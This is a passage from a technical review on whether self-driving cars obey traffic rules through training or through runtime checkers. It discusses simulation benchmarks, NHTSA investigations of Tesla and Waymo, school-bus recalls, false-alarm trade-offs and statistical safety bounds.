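| PlanT-2, rules imposed | 82.6 | 98.0 | 79.6 | 38.8 | 67.3 |
| CaRL, rules imposed | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |

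The ordinary planners' very low scores are weak evidence that trained-in compliance fails. These planners had no explicit access to the rules, and the researchers seem to have added the sign input for the fine-tuned version. A planner that can't recognize a no-entry sign will naturally take the shortest road. The scores do show that a general driving measure is a poor guide to whether a planner obeys signs. CaRL had the best conventional driving score of the eight planners and the lowest rate of obeying the sign and arriving.

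The fine-tuned planner is much better evidence, and it favours training. The planner had failed nearly every test, but after fine-tuning on 800 scenes of each type, it passed most of them on roads it had not seen.

PlanT-2 also allows a rough comparison between teaching a rule and imposing it. Its success rate was 72.3% with fine-tuning and 67.3% with the rules imposed. But fine-tuning also made PlanT-2 a better driver on this kind of map, cutting its collision rate from 43.3% to 12.0%, compared with 28.5% when the rules were imposed. Imposing the rule worked better for giving way, by 25 points. The researchers didn't try the obvious next test, which was to impose the rules on the fine-tuned planner.

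### Failing to see a sign or failing to act on it

The simulator gives the planners each sign's type directly, so no failure in this test comes from a camera missing a sign. The fine-tuned planner's failures must come from how it used the sign types.

Most of the failures were failures to finish the drive. In 24.7% of the 5,800 test drives, the car committed no violation but didn't reach its destination, and it disobeyed the sign in only 3.4%. With one of the mandatory-direction signs, it never broke the rule but succeeded in only 36% of drives and collided in 37.5%. Violations were concentrated in rules that depend on other people. The planner complied about 81% of the time at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, which together account for over a third of its violations.

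The headline compliance rate of 96.6% is probably too high. It counts every drive without a recorded violation as compliant, including those in which the car crashed or got stuck before finishing. If all of these unfinished drives would have ended in a violation, compliance would be about 72%.

To check that the planner was responding to the signs, the researchers hid the sign types in 580 of the scenes but left the posts in place. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, and in the obstacle scenes from 89.4% to 11.9%. This shows that the planner had learned to use the signs, so a real car's compliance would depend heavily on how well its cameras detected them. If the cameras missed one sign in 20, and a missed sign had the same effect as a hidden one, compliance would fall from about 90% to 87%.

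With the signs visible, compliance is 90.3% in these 580 scenes and 96.6% in the full test, although the 580 are an even sample of the same 5,800 scenes. At pedestrian crossings, it is 100% in the sample and about 81% in the full test. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the effect of hiding the signs is far too large for the differences to matter.

Every type of sign in the test also appears in training, so the test shows that developers can teach a rarely used rule by supplying plenty of examples. It doesn't show how the planner would treat a type of sign that wasn't in its training data. The benchmark also leaves out restrictions that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles, which would exclude many school-zone limits, and it doesn't systematically test several rules at once.

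### Strange behaviour that nobody trained for

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested planners trained on the standard nuPlan data in scenarios kept out of training. They built over 230 scenarios of more than 50 types by adding people and vehicles to real nuPlan scenes. A vision-language model controlled these people and vehicles, each with written instructions, such as fetching an object or boarding a vehicle.

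One part of the benchmark focuses on collisions. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a drive scores 0 overall if the car is at fault in a collision.

| Planner | Kind | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM Hybrid | Rule-based and learned | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| PDM Closed | Rule-based | 0.855 | 0.767 | 0.644 |
| PLUTO | Learned | 0.924 | 0.664 | 0.616 |
| Car-following formula | Rule-based | 0.818 | 0.507 | 0.409 |
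| PlanTF | Learned | 0.861 | 0.459 | 0.380 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 0.935 | 0.425 | 0.373 |

Two older learned planners scored even lower overall. Diffusion Planner made the most progress of any planner but had one of the lowest safety scores. It seems to have kept driving as it would in ordinary traffic. But PLUTO, also a learned planner, came close to the best rule-based planner, so the results don't show that learned planners must fail in rare situations.

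The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the faster planners. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues recorded the added people's movements in advance and replayed them for every planner, so a pedestrian who would have waited for an approaching car may walk in front of it. *Fail2Drive* pairs each unusual scene with an ordinary version, but Gu and colleagues do not, so nobody can tell how much of a low score in their test comes from the strangeness of the scene.

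The other part of the benchmark includes instructions from traffic police, areas the car should keep out of, and situations in which it should or shouldn't sound its horn. The added people do react in this part. Gu and colleagues tested whether a language model's general knowledge helps by having one advise the car-following formula every two seconds. The penalty for breaking scenario-specific constraints, such as entering a forbidden area, fell only from 0.574 to 0.561. When they also let the model issue stop commands, the penalty fell to 0.146, but progress fell from 0.600 to 0.395 and the overall score was lower than with the formula alone.

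This is some evidence against the idea that general knowledge will make up for gaps in driving data, but the test was limited. The model wasn't part of a trained driving policy, and the paper's main results don't separate police instructions from the other cases. The same model also controlled the simulated people, which could have made them easier for it to interpret than real people.

### Driving in a country with different roads

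In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate drivers in Boston and then tested it in simulated scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in 42% of the nine-second scenes and went off the road in over a third. Similarly, a policy trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on.

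The change of country lowered the success rate by about 13 points, to 42%. A policy trained on recordings from Singapore itself succeeded only 55% of the time there, so imitating 3,200 short scenes works badly even without a change of country.

Wang and colleagues then let the Boston policy practise by self-play on Singapore's map, without any recordings of driving there. They rewarded it for reaching its goal, penalised it for crashing or leaving the road, and kept it close to the original policy. Its success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on which version of the policy they chose. The same practice on Boston's map helped much less. The policy therefore did have to encounter the new situation in training, but a map was enough to simulate it.

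*TerraZero* (2026) reports a more optimistic result. A self-play policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 in Singapore on a measure of how closely driving resembles people's, almost the same as the 0.748 scored by a policy whose training included Singapore. This probably differs from Wang and colleagues' result because their Boston policy began by copying people who keep right. The *TerraZero* policy was rewarded for progress along whatever lanes it was placed on, and it apparently learned to follow the direction of the lanes rather than keep to one side of the road.

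Both results are encouraging about road layout, which a map describes, but they are weaker evidence about traffic law. Wang and colleagues count reaching the goal as success even if the car broke a rule on the way, and driving like a human doesn't prove that a policy drives legally. A map of lanes also doesn't show whether a car may turn right on red, which Wayve's cars had to learn separately for each country. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local conventions remain hard to capture this way, and they don't claim that their policies are ready for real roads.

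### Red lights and wrong-way driving in Teslas

The evidence from public roads is different because it begins with complaints. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, covers an estimated 2.88 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed.

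Many of the incidents involve red lights. Six crash reports each describe a car entering a junction on red and hitting other vehicles, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report allege that the car didn't stop fully, didn't stay stopped, or misread the light. In at least some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely, then driven on while the light was still red.

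Two crash reports, 18 complaints and two media reports form a second group, in which cars entered oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn into a road the wrong way. Another 11 reports describe cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a lane marked for going straight. Some incidents appear in more than one group.

Stopping at a red light is one of the most common rules in driving, so most of these cases involve a common rule, possibly in an unusual place. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. The document doesn't describe what was unusual about the junction or what Tesla changed, so it is unclear whether the fix would help at similar junctions.

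By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. In a letter to Tesla that day, the agency requested most of the information an outsider would need to interpret them. For each crash, it asked how the software classified the signals and signs, whether those classifications were correct, and what the software planned to do. The answers would distinguish failures to detect a light from failures to act on it. NHTSA also asked how many miles cars have driven with the software on and how consistently the software obeys each kind of rule. The request also covers violations at railway crossings.

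Tesla did not immediately comment when the investigation opened, and it released a software update the same week (Carrier Management, 2025). In January it told NHTSA that answering three large requests in short succession was "unduly burdensome". According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla's keyword search had returned many records unrelated to violations, and staff still had 8,313 to review by hand.

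NHTSA agreed to several extensions. NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to list its relevant software changes, and the agency's March 2026 memo set a series of deadlines for crash data, ending on 17 April. The case was still at its preliminary stage then, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have closed it, upgraded it or obtained a recall since.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation that deals more directly with unusual conditions, assessing how the same software copes with reduced visibility. It moved the investigation to the more advanced "engineering analysis" stage in March 2026. Electrek reported that the investigation then covered nine incidents, including one in which a pedestrian died, with six more under review. However, these crashes don't show which traffic rules the cars broke.

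### Speeding in school zones

School-zone speed limits are an example of a rule that seldom applies. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated 9 October, lists a fleet of about 1,000 cars and four incidents, with no crashes. The petitioner supplied three links to video.

This was not yet a full investigation. The agency has 120 days, until about 21 January 2027, to grant or deny the petition, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026). Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

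If the allegation is right, the cars might be missing the sign, failing to work out that the school-zone limit is in force at that hour, or recognising the limit and following faster traffic anyway. Each cause needs a different remedy, and penalising speeding during training would directly address only the last.

### What the Tesla cases cannot show

None of these files contains a count of how often the cars obeyed. The opening document has 25 reports about red lights. If cars using the software had met 10 million red lights, that would be one violation in 400,000, which would be impressive. But if people reported only one violation in a thousand, the actual rate would be one in 400, which would be alarming. The public documents are consistent with both rates. The mileage NHTSA asked for would help, but it would give a rate per mile rather than per red light.

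Human supervision also makes the figures harder to interpret. Nearly all the cars in the larger investigation have a driver who is supposed to watch the road and take over, so drivers probably prevented some violations by braking first. Other violations may have happened because the driver was relying on the software. NHTSA is examining whether people had enough warning to intervene. Some robotaxis also carry human safety monitors.

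Tesla has also disclosed little about the software's internal design, so it is unclear whether the violations got past a runtime checker as well as the training, or whether the software has no checker and only trained-in compliance failed. The cases do show that a widely used, largely learned system can break basic traffic rules, sometimes repeatedly in one place.

### Which kinds of rarity the evidence covers

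The evidence that trained-in compliance holds is strongest for rules that seldom apply on the road but that developers can cover with many training examples. *TrafficSignBench* gives good evidence that a planner can learn such rules, at least in simulation and when it is told which sign it is facing. Compliance is still weak for rules about giving way. No public data show how often learned systems comply at railway crossings or in school zones on real roads.

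Compliance in unusual conditions is important but has had too little testing. The icy-road result covers one rule and a policy that was never used to drive, and the reduced-visibility investigation did not compare its results with clear weather.

So far, whether trained-in compliance holds in situations absent from training depends on what is new. Policies trained with rewards can adapt to unfamiliar road layouts when they have a map. When people behaved in unfamiliar ways, most of the learned planners tested did badly, and advice from a language model improved compliance mainly by making the car stop.

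## What does a runtime checker miss?

A hand-written runtime checker doesn't learn from examples, so it tests a rule that applies once in 1,000 km the same way as one that applies at every junction. But its formal guarantee holds only if the sensing is accurate, the rule is correct and the fallback is safe, and none of these is certain on a public road.

### Missing facts, wrong rules and exceptions

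Suppose low sun hides the van from the car's sensors, and they detect the next vehicle instead, 90 metres ahead and also doing 20 m/s. The checker subtracts the 35-metre safe gap, gets a margin of +55 metres and accepts the plan, although the car is only 30 metres behind the van. The formula and arithmetic are right, but the distance is to the wrong vehicle. If the policy uses the same sensor data, it will probably make the same mistake, and the checker won't catch it.

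The rule itself may also be wrong. Hajieghrary and colleagues wrote 25 driving rules to grade planners in simulation. A car breaks their stop-sign rule if it moves faster than 0.5 m/s within 5 metres of the sign. Read literally, this means a car that stops and then drives off breaks the rule, while one that creeps past at 0.4 m/s without stopping obeys it. (The full program may excuse a car that has already stopped, but the published list gives only the thresholds.) The flaw does little harm when the rule is used to compare planners on the same roads. But a checker that enforced the rule as written would reject every plan to leave the sign at normal speed, so the car could get stuck there.

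Other rules have exceptions. A green light lets a car proceed unless a police officer is holding traffic, so a checker that tests only the light will accept a plan to drive past the officer. It will also reject a lawful plan to go through a red light when an officer waves the car on. The system has to recognise the officer and work out which vehicles the gesture is meant for, which can't be written as a one-line formula. In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had fixed the problem before it filed the recall, but doesn't explain whether the cars missed the signals or misread them.

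### Waymo and stopped school buses

The best-documented case involves school buses. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out on the left. A second arm, which makes children walk where the bus driver can see them, was out at the front.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down the road past its entire left side. The car passed the bus's front arm near students who were getting off, and then the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

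According to the news report *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the driveway and the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign. If so, a checker with a perfect school-bus rule but the same view would have had no reason to apply the rule. Waymo's explanation fits the start of the manoeuvre better than the end, when the car drove past the extended stop arm. A checker that tested only for collisions would probably have accepted the whole plan, because the car hit nobody.

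Waymo later gave a different cause for a group of other incidents, in which its cars stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 10 December, the software included a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While waiting for a school bus, the system sometimes determined that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

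Two reasonable rules conflicted because one required the car to stay still for the bus and the other required it to move out of the bus's way.

The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The fault appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. A rule can therefore start to fail when engineers change only other parts of the software. Testing the rule on its own, with the old predictions as inputs, might not reveal the problem.

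The report doesn't identify the component that made the decision. The feature could be part of the learned policy, the onboard validation layer or something else, and it is unclear whether the validation layer tested these plans against school-bus law. The report also doesn't mention Atlanta. Its first known case happened on the same day as the Atlanta one, but that car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) before proceeding, so it may not have been the car in Atlanta.

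Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix before the next regular update, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

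### Violations after the fix

In a letter to Waymo, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. In one case, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025).

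Those five cases are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars didn't get it until 17 November. Later cases are stronger evidence. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January 2026. That is five more in roughly two months, about half the earlier pace, though schools were closed for part of that time.

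The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, gives a preliminary account of one of the January cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

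The car had behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. A checker that accepted the answer would have treated the school-bus rule as inactive and let the car go. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't cover how much weight the software gave the answer or whether the car's own sensors had detected the stop arms.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers break this law too, and Waymo considered how often they do before deciding on the recall. But Phil Koopman, a safety researcher, argues that Waymo's cars are much worse than people at stopping for school buses. He also warns in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a "material improvement" is easier to achieve from a very poor starting point.

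On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency has kept the total confidential.

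Most of the incidents came after the update, but that doesn't mean the cars got worse, because the later period was much longer. The first known case came eight weeks before the end of the update, and the query came about 50 weeks after it. If 40% of the incidents came in the first period and 60% in the second, the weekly number fell by about three-quarters. But a fix that fully worked would have left few incidents or none, and NHTSA now wants to know what caused the later ones.

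Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and supports further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. Several months without a citation are encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. The first known case in Waymo's recall report didn't lead to a citation.

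### Ranking the rules

Engineers can settle conflicts between rules in advance by ranking them. In a strict ranking, the system follows a lower rule only as far as the higher ones allow, so the car would not pass a stopped school bus however much traffic it was blocking. In a weighted ranking, a large enough violation of a lower rule can outweigh a small violation of a higher one.

Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner, published in July 2026, ranks its four tiers by weight. The weights are 100 million for safety, 100,000 for traffic regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency. The planner multiplies each weight by the square of the violation, so breaking the road-edge limit by 10 centimetres incurs the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by about 3.2 m/s (11 km/h).

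The researchers ran the planner in 150 simulated scenes built from Waymo's recordings and graded it on their 25 rules. Two of the rules measure how closely the car follows the path the human driver took in the recording, so the human scores 100% on them by definition, and a planner loses points for choosing a different lawful path. On the 16 rules about safety and traffic law, the planner complied 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human's driving. Two simpler planners scored 91.8% and 91.5%.

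One version weighted all four tiers equally to test whether the ranking mattered. The table shows how each version's compliance with those 16 rules compares to the human's.

| Version | Weight on each tier | Difference from the human (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 | −0.04 |
| Unranked | 10,000 for all | −0.91 |
| Unranked, larger penalties | 100 million for all | −1.03 |

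Making every rule equally strict gave the worst result, which suggests that ranking the rules helps and that larger penalties can't replace the ranking. The effect is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the ranked planner (−1.07 to +0.52) includes both of the other results.

Ranking a rule highly also didn't guarantee compliance. The planner's top tier covers the rule against driving onto surfaces such as kerbs, yet compliance with it fell from 99.98% for the human to 97.12% for the planner, the largest drop on any of the 16 rules. Such failures were concentrated in the scenes where the planner's path differed most from the human's. Twelve of the 25 rules, including those on stop signs and giving way at crossings, have no term of their own in the planner. It scored 98.8% for stop signs, but few scenes had one nearby, so the score is weak evidence of how it handles them.

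### False alarms

A checker can also intervene when nothing is wrong. The recorded human driver often broke several of the 25 rules, complying with the rule on sideways clearance in only about 55% of time steps, the rule on drifting towards neighbouring vehicles in 81%, and the rule on following distance in 86%. A checker that enforced the clearance rule would therefore have flagged this person's driving almost half the time.

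The thresholds are a more likely cause of the high violation rates than the scoring method, which Hajieghrary and colleagues largely blame. Their scoring divides violations by all time steps instead of only those in which the rule applied, which can't raise the rates. The clearance threshold, however, is 1.25 metres, and a car 2 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.75 metres between it and a vehicle parked along the lane's edge. Replay may also have added some violations, because the recorded driver couldn't react to the simulated traffic.

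The researchers' following-distance rule requires a gap of at least 2.5 seconds, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s, so a car driving 30 metres behind a van at that speed is 20 metres too close. The planner targets a gap of only 1.5 seconds, or 30 metres, so it would be unlikely to slow down. The researchers recommend using their scores only to compare planners until someone recalibrates the thresholds.

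Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. In the safe-gap formula, the most important choice is how hard to assume the vehicle ahead might brake. The table shows how this choice affects the result for the car 30 metres behind the van, with the other values as before.

| Hardest braking the checker allows for | Gap required | Verdict at 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 10 m | Accept |
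| 6 m/s² | 26.7 m | Accept |
| 8 m/s² | 35 m | Reject |
| 10 m/s² | 40 m | Reject |

From 30 metres behind, the car will hit the van if the van brakes to a stop at more than about 6.7 m/s². A checker that allows for braking of up to 6 m/s² misses this danger, while one that allows for up to 8 m/s² intervenes. If the van brakes harder than about 6.7 m/s² once in every 100,000 times a car follows it at this distance, the stricter checker intervenes 100,000 times to prevent one crash.

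Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the checker intervenes. Slowing by 3 km/h for a few seconds has almost no downside. But if the checker brings the car to a full stop each time, and more than one stop in 100,000 causes an equally bad rear-end crash, it does more harm than good.

Such crashes are easy to cause. Suppose another driver is driving 20 metres behind the car, also at 20 m/s, when the fallback starts braking at 4 m/s². If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they will hit the car at about 22 km/h. The driver was following too closely and may be legally at fault, but the crash would not have happened without the false alarm.

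Even a very low error rate can produce frequent errors. A checker that tests ten plans a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in 10,000 is a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason three or four times an hour. To reduce that to once in 100 hours, the checker could make only one such error in 3.6 million decisions. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate incidents than these figures suggest. Raising the threshold can even increase violations, as Sun and colleagues found with REDriver.

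### When stopping is the hazard

A fallback can be dangerous even when the checker was right to reject the plan. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in a fast motorway lane may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. A stopped car can also endanger people elsewhere. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (2026) describes a robotaxi that briefly blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin. The article calls the reaction to the incident overblown, because the car soon moved and another ambulance had stopped just up the road. It doesn't explain why the car had stopped, so this may not have been a fallback.

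The incident shows why Waymo needs a feature that moves its cars out of the way of priority vehicles. Removing that feature would have solved the school-bus conflict but left cars more likely to block ambulances. Changing the order of the two rules was a better solution, though it raises the question of what the car should do if an ambulance comes up behind it while it is waiting for a school bus.

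### Correcting a checker rule by rule

Advocates of runtime checking can still argue that a checker's failures are easier to repair than a learned policy's. An engineer can find the rule that failed, see which inputs it received and change it without retraining the policy. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner, for example, makes a log entry at each time step. According to the log, the planner relaxed the collision limit in 2.5% of steps, the speed limit in 1.6% and the requirement to stay near the route in about 17%.

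The school-bus recall partly supports this argument. Waymo traced a puzzling behaviour to a conflict between two aims and changed their order across the fleet within eight weeks of the first known case. But much of Waymo's system is learned, and the recall report doesn't attribute the fault to a checker, so engineers may also be able to diagnose systems other than hand-written checkers this way.

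Finding one cause of a failure doesn't rule out others. The car in Austin in January passed a bus after a remote assistant's mistake, and reordering two rules wouldn't prevent that. Each correction can also cause problems elsewhere, as the August change to Waymo's predictions did, so engineers have to retest the whole system even if they changed only one rule.

A runtime checker can't enforce a rule against entering closed lanes if the car doesn't detect that a lane is closed. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect and avoid these zones. The planned remedy suggests that detection was at least part of the problem.

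By October, Waymo's cars were driving on freeways again. Rivers reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. One car also drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall, this time for all 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, it was still working on a software fix.

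## Which approach gives stronger evidence of safety?

After testing a trained policy, a developer can put an upper limit on how often it breaks a rule in situations like the ones tested. A runtime checker's proof also covers plans nobody tested, but only if its assumptions hold. A regulator who wants to know how often the car will run a red light can get the answer directly from the tests, but can get a rate from the proof only after someone measures how often its assumptions fail.

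### How much a clean record proves

A policy that runs each red light with probability p gets through n lights without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n crossings without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one per million crossings therefore takes about three million crossings without a violation.

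A large fleet can collect that much data quickly if the rule applies often. In autumn 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving some two million miles (3.2 million km) a week, so at one red light per kilometre it would have needed about a week. For a rule that applies once per 1,000 km, supporting the same claim would take three billion km of driving, or about 18 years at that pace.

The test also fails many good policies. A policy that runs one light in two million is twice as good as the target, yet it has a 78% chance of at least one violation in three million crossings. To have a 90% chance of no violations, a policy would need a violation rate about 28 times lower than the target.

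Deaths are rarer still. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which EU authorities approve driverless vehicles, gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Manufacturers would need 30 million hours without a death to show from their driving record alone that they meet this target. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 900 million km, or more than five years of driving at Waymo's 2025 pace. The regulation lets manufacturers use other measures if they can justify them.

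One way to get evidence sooner is to count warning signs instead of crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators to a UN working group, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The lower score for time to collision fits the weakness of collision forecasts for the car and the van. But the data come from human drivers, and a policy that reacts faster than a person may crash less often at the same following distance.

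### Frames, junctions and new versions

The 3/n bound requires independent encounters, and driving data rarely provides them. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 100 nearly identical frames during a ten-second wait at a light. Three million correct frames may therefore represent only 30,000 encounters, which support a bound of one violation in 10,000 rather than one in a million.

Separate crossings can also be related. Suppose a fleet makes its three million crossings at 500 junctions. If the policy's failures depend on something about the junction, as the repeated Tesla incidents in Joppa suggest, the useful sample is the 500 junctions. Even if the fleet records no violations, the policy could fail every time at up to 0.6% of similar junctions elsewhere, or about one in 170, because of their layout.

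The bound applies to one set of weights, and a retrained version may mishandle lights the old one handled correctly. Testing every version afresh doesn't fully solve this problem if the developer releases the first one that passes. Suppose 20 successive versions each run one red light per million crossings on average. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record over three million new crossings, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. A developer testing many versions needs to set a stricter target or keep some test data back for the version it chooses.

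### Measuring the assumptions instead

If a checker's proof is correct, a violation can happen only when one of the proof's assumptions fails. The chance of a violation is therefore no more than the sum of the chances that each assumption fails. If there are six assumptions and each fails once in a million encounters, there are at most six violations per million encounters.

Improving on that through clean driving alone would be slow. For the total to fall to one per million, each assumption could fail only once in six million encounters, and showing that would take 18 million clean encounters. But engineers can get much of the evidence in other ways. They can measure the car's braking on a wet test track, time the checker's software on a bench, and record ordinary traffic, with no self-driving car present, to learn how hard vans brake. All of these measurements remain valid after the policy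 is retrained.

A proof of the runtime checker is strong evidence that it will catch a bad plan when it has correct information about its surroundings, but only driving in real conditions can show how often the car fails to see a van. Krasowski and colleagues recommend methods with probabilistic guarantees when nobody can set firm bounds on measurement error, and they accept that such methods will sometimes let an unsafe action through. Their recommendation seems to apply to a camera that can miss a van in low sun.

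### When both layers fail together

The usual argument for combining training with a checker is that both would have to fail for the car to break a rule. Suppose the policy breaks a rule once in 10,000 encounters and the checker misses 1% of violations. If the failures are independent, the car breaks the rule in one encounter in a million (1/10,000 × 1/100).

Now suppose that half of the policy's violations come from perception errors that the checker shares. It misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

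1/10,000 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 5 in 100,000

That is about 50 times the rate for independent failures. The table shows how the result changes with the share of violations that come from common errors. The last column assumes the checker catches every violation except the ones that come from common errors.

| Violations from shared errors | Violations per million, checker misses 1% of the rest | Violations per million, checker misses none of the rest |
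|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 50.0 |

When half of the violations come from errors that the policy and checker share, perfecting the checker's rules removes only 1% of the violations that get past the checker. Giving the checker another source of information, such as its own radar, helps far more. If the radar missed the van in only 5% of the cases where the policy's cameras missed it, the violation rate would fall from 50.5 to 3 per million.

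If the policy and the checker failed independently, testing would also require much less driving. A developer could show that the policy produces a bad plan in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters by completing 30,000 encounters without one, and that the checker misses fewer than 1% of bad plans by giving it 300 and seeing it reject them all. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million, with about a hundredth of the driving needed to show this by testing the whole system. However, engineers usually give the checker correct information about the surroundings in such tests, which therefore leave out the errors it shares with the policy.

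To include them, the developer would have to observe how the checker handles violations that the policy commits on real roads. If the policy violates the rule once in 10,000 encounters, observing 300 violations takes about three million encounters, as much driving as testing the whole system directly would take. Simulating sensor faults can reduce the driving needed, but only for kinds of fault that engineers already know about.

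### Proving things about the network itself

Some researchers try to prove that a trained network obeys a rule, which would give trained-in compliance a guarantee of its own. A toy policy shows how this works. It chooses the car's speed behind a van doing 20 m/s, using one unit of a kind common in neural networks, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold:

speed = 20 − 0.2 × max(0, 35 − gap)

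At 30 metres it chooses 19 m/s, just under the highest compliant speed of 19.07. Rearranging the safe-gap formula gives the highest compliant speed at any gap:

highest compliant speed = −2 + √(204 + 8 × gap)

Plotted against the gap, the highest compliant speed is a curve that bulges upwards, and the policy's speed is a straight line until the gap reaches 35 metres. The two meet at gaps of 15 and 35 metres, so the line lies below the curve everywhere in between. Beyond 35 metres, the policy stays at 20 m/s while the highest compliant speed keeps rising. The policy therefore obeys the rule at every gap of 15 metres or more, including untested ones. The same calculation also shows violations, such as at a gap of 10 metres, where the policy chooses 15 m/s but the limit is 14.85 m/s.

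A real network has many units, each of which can be on or off. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification software can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still verified several properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft.

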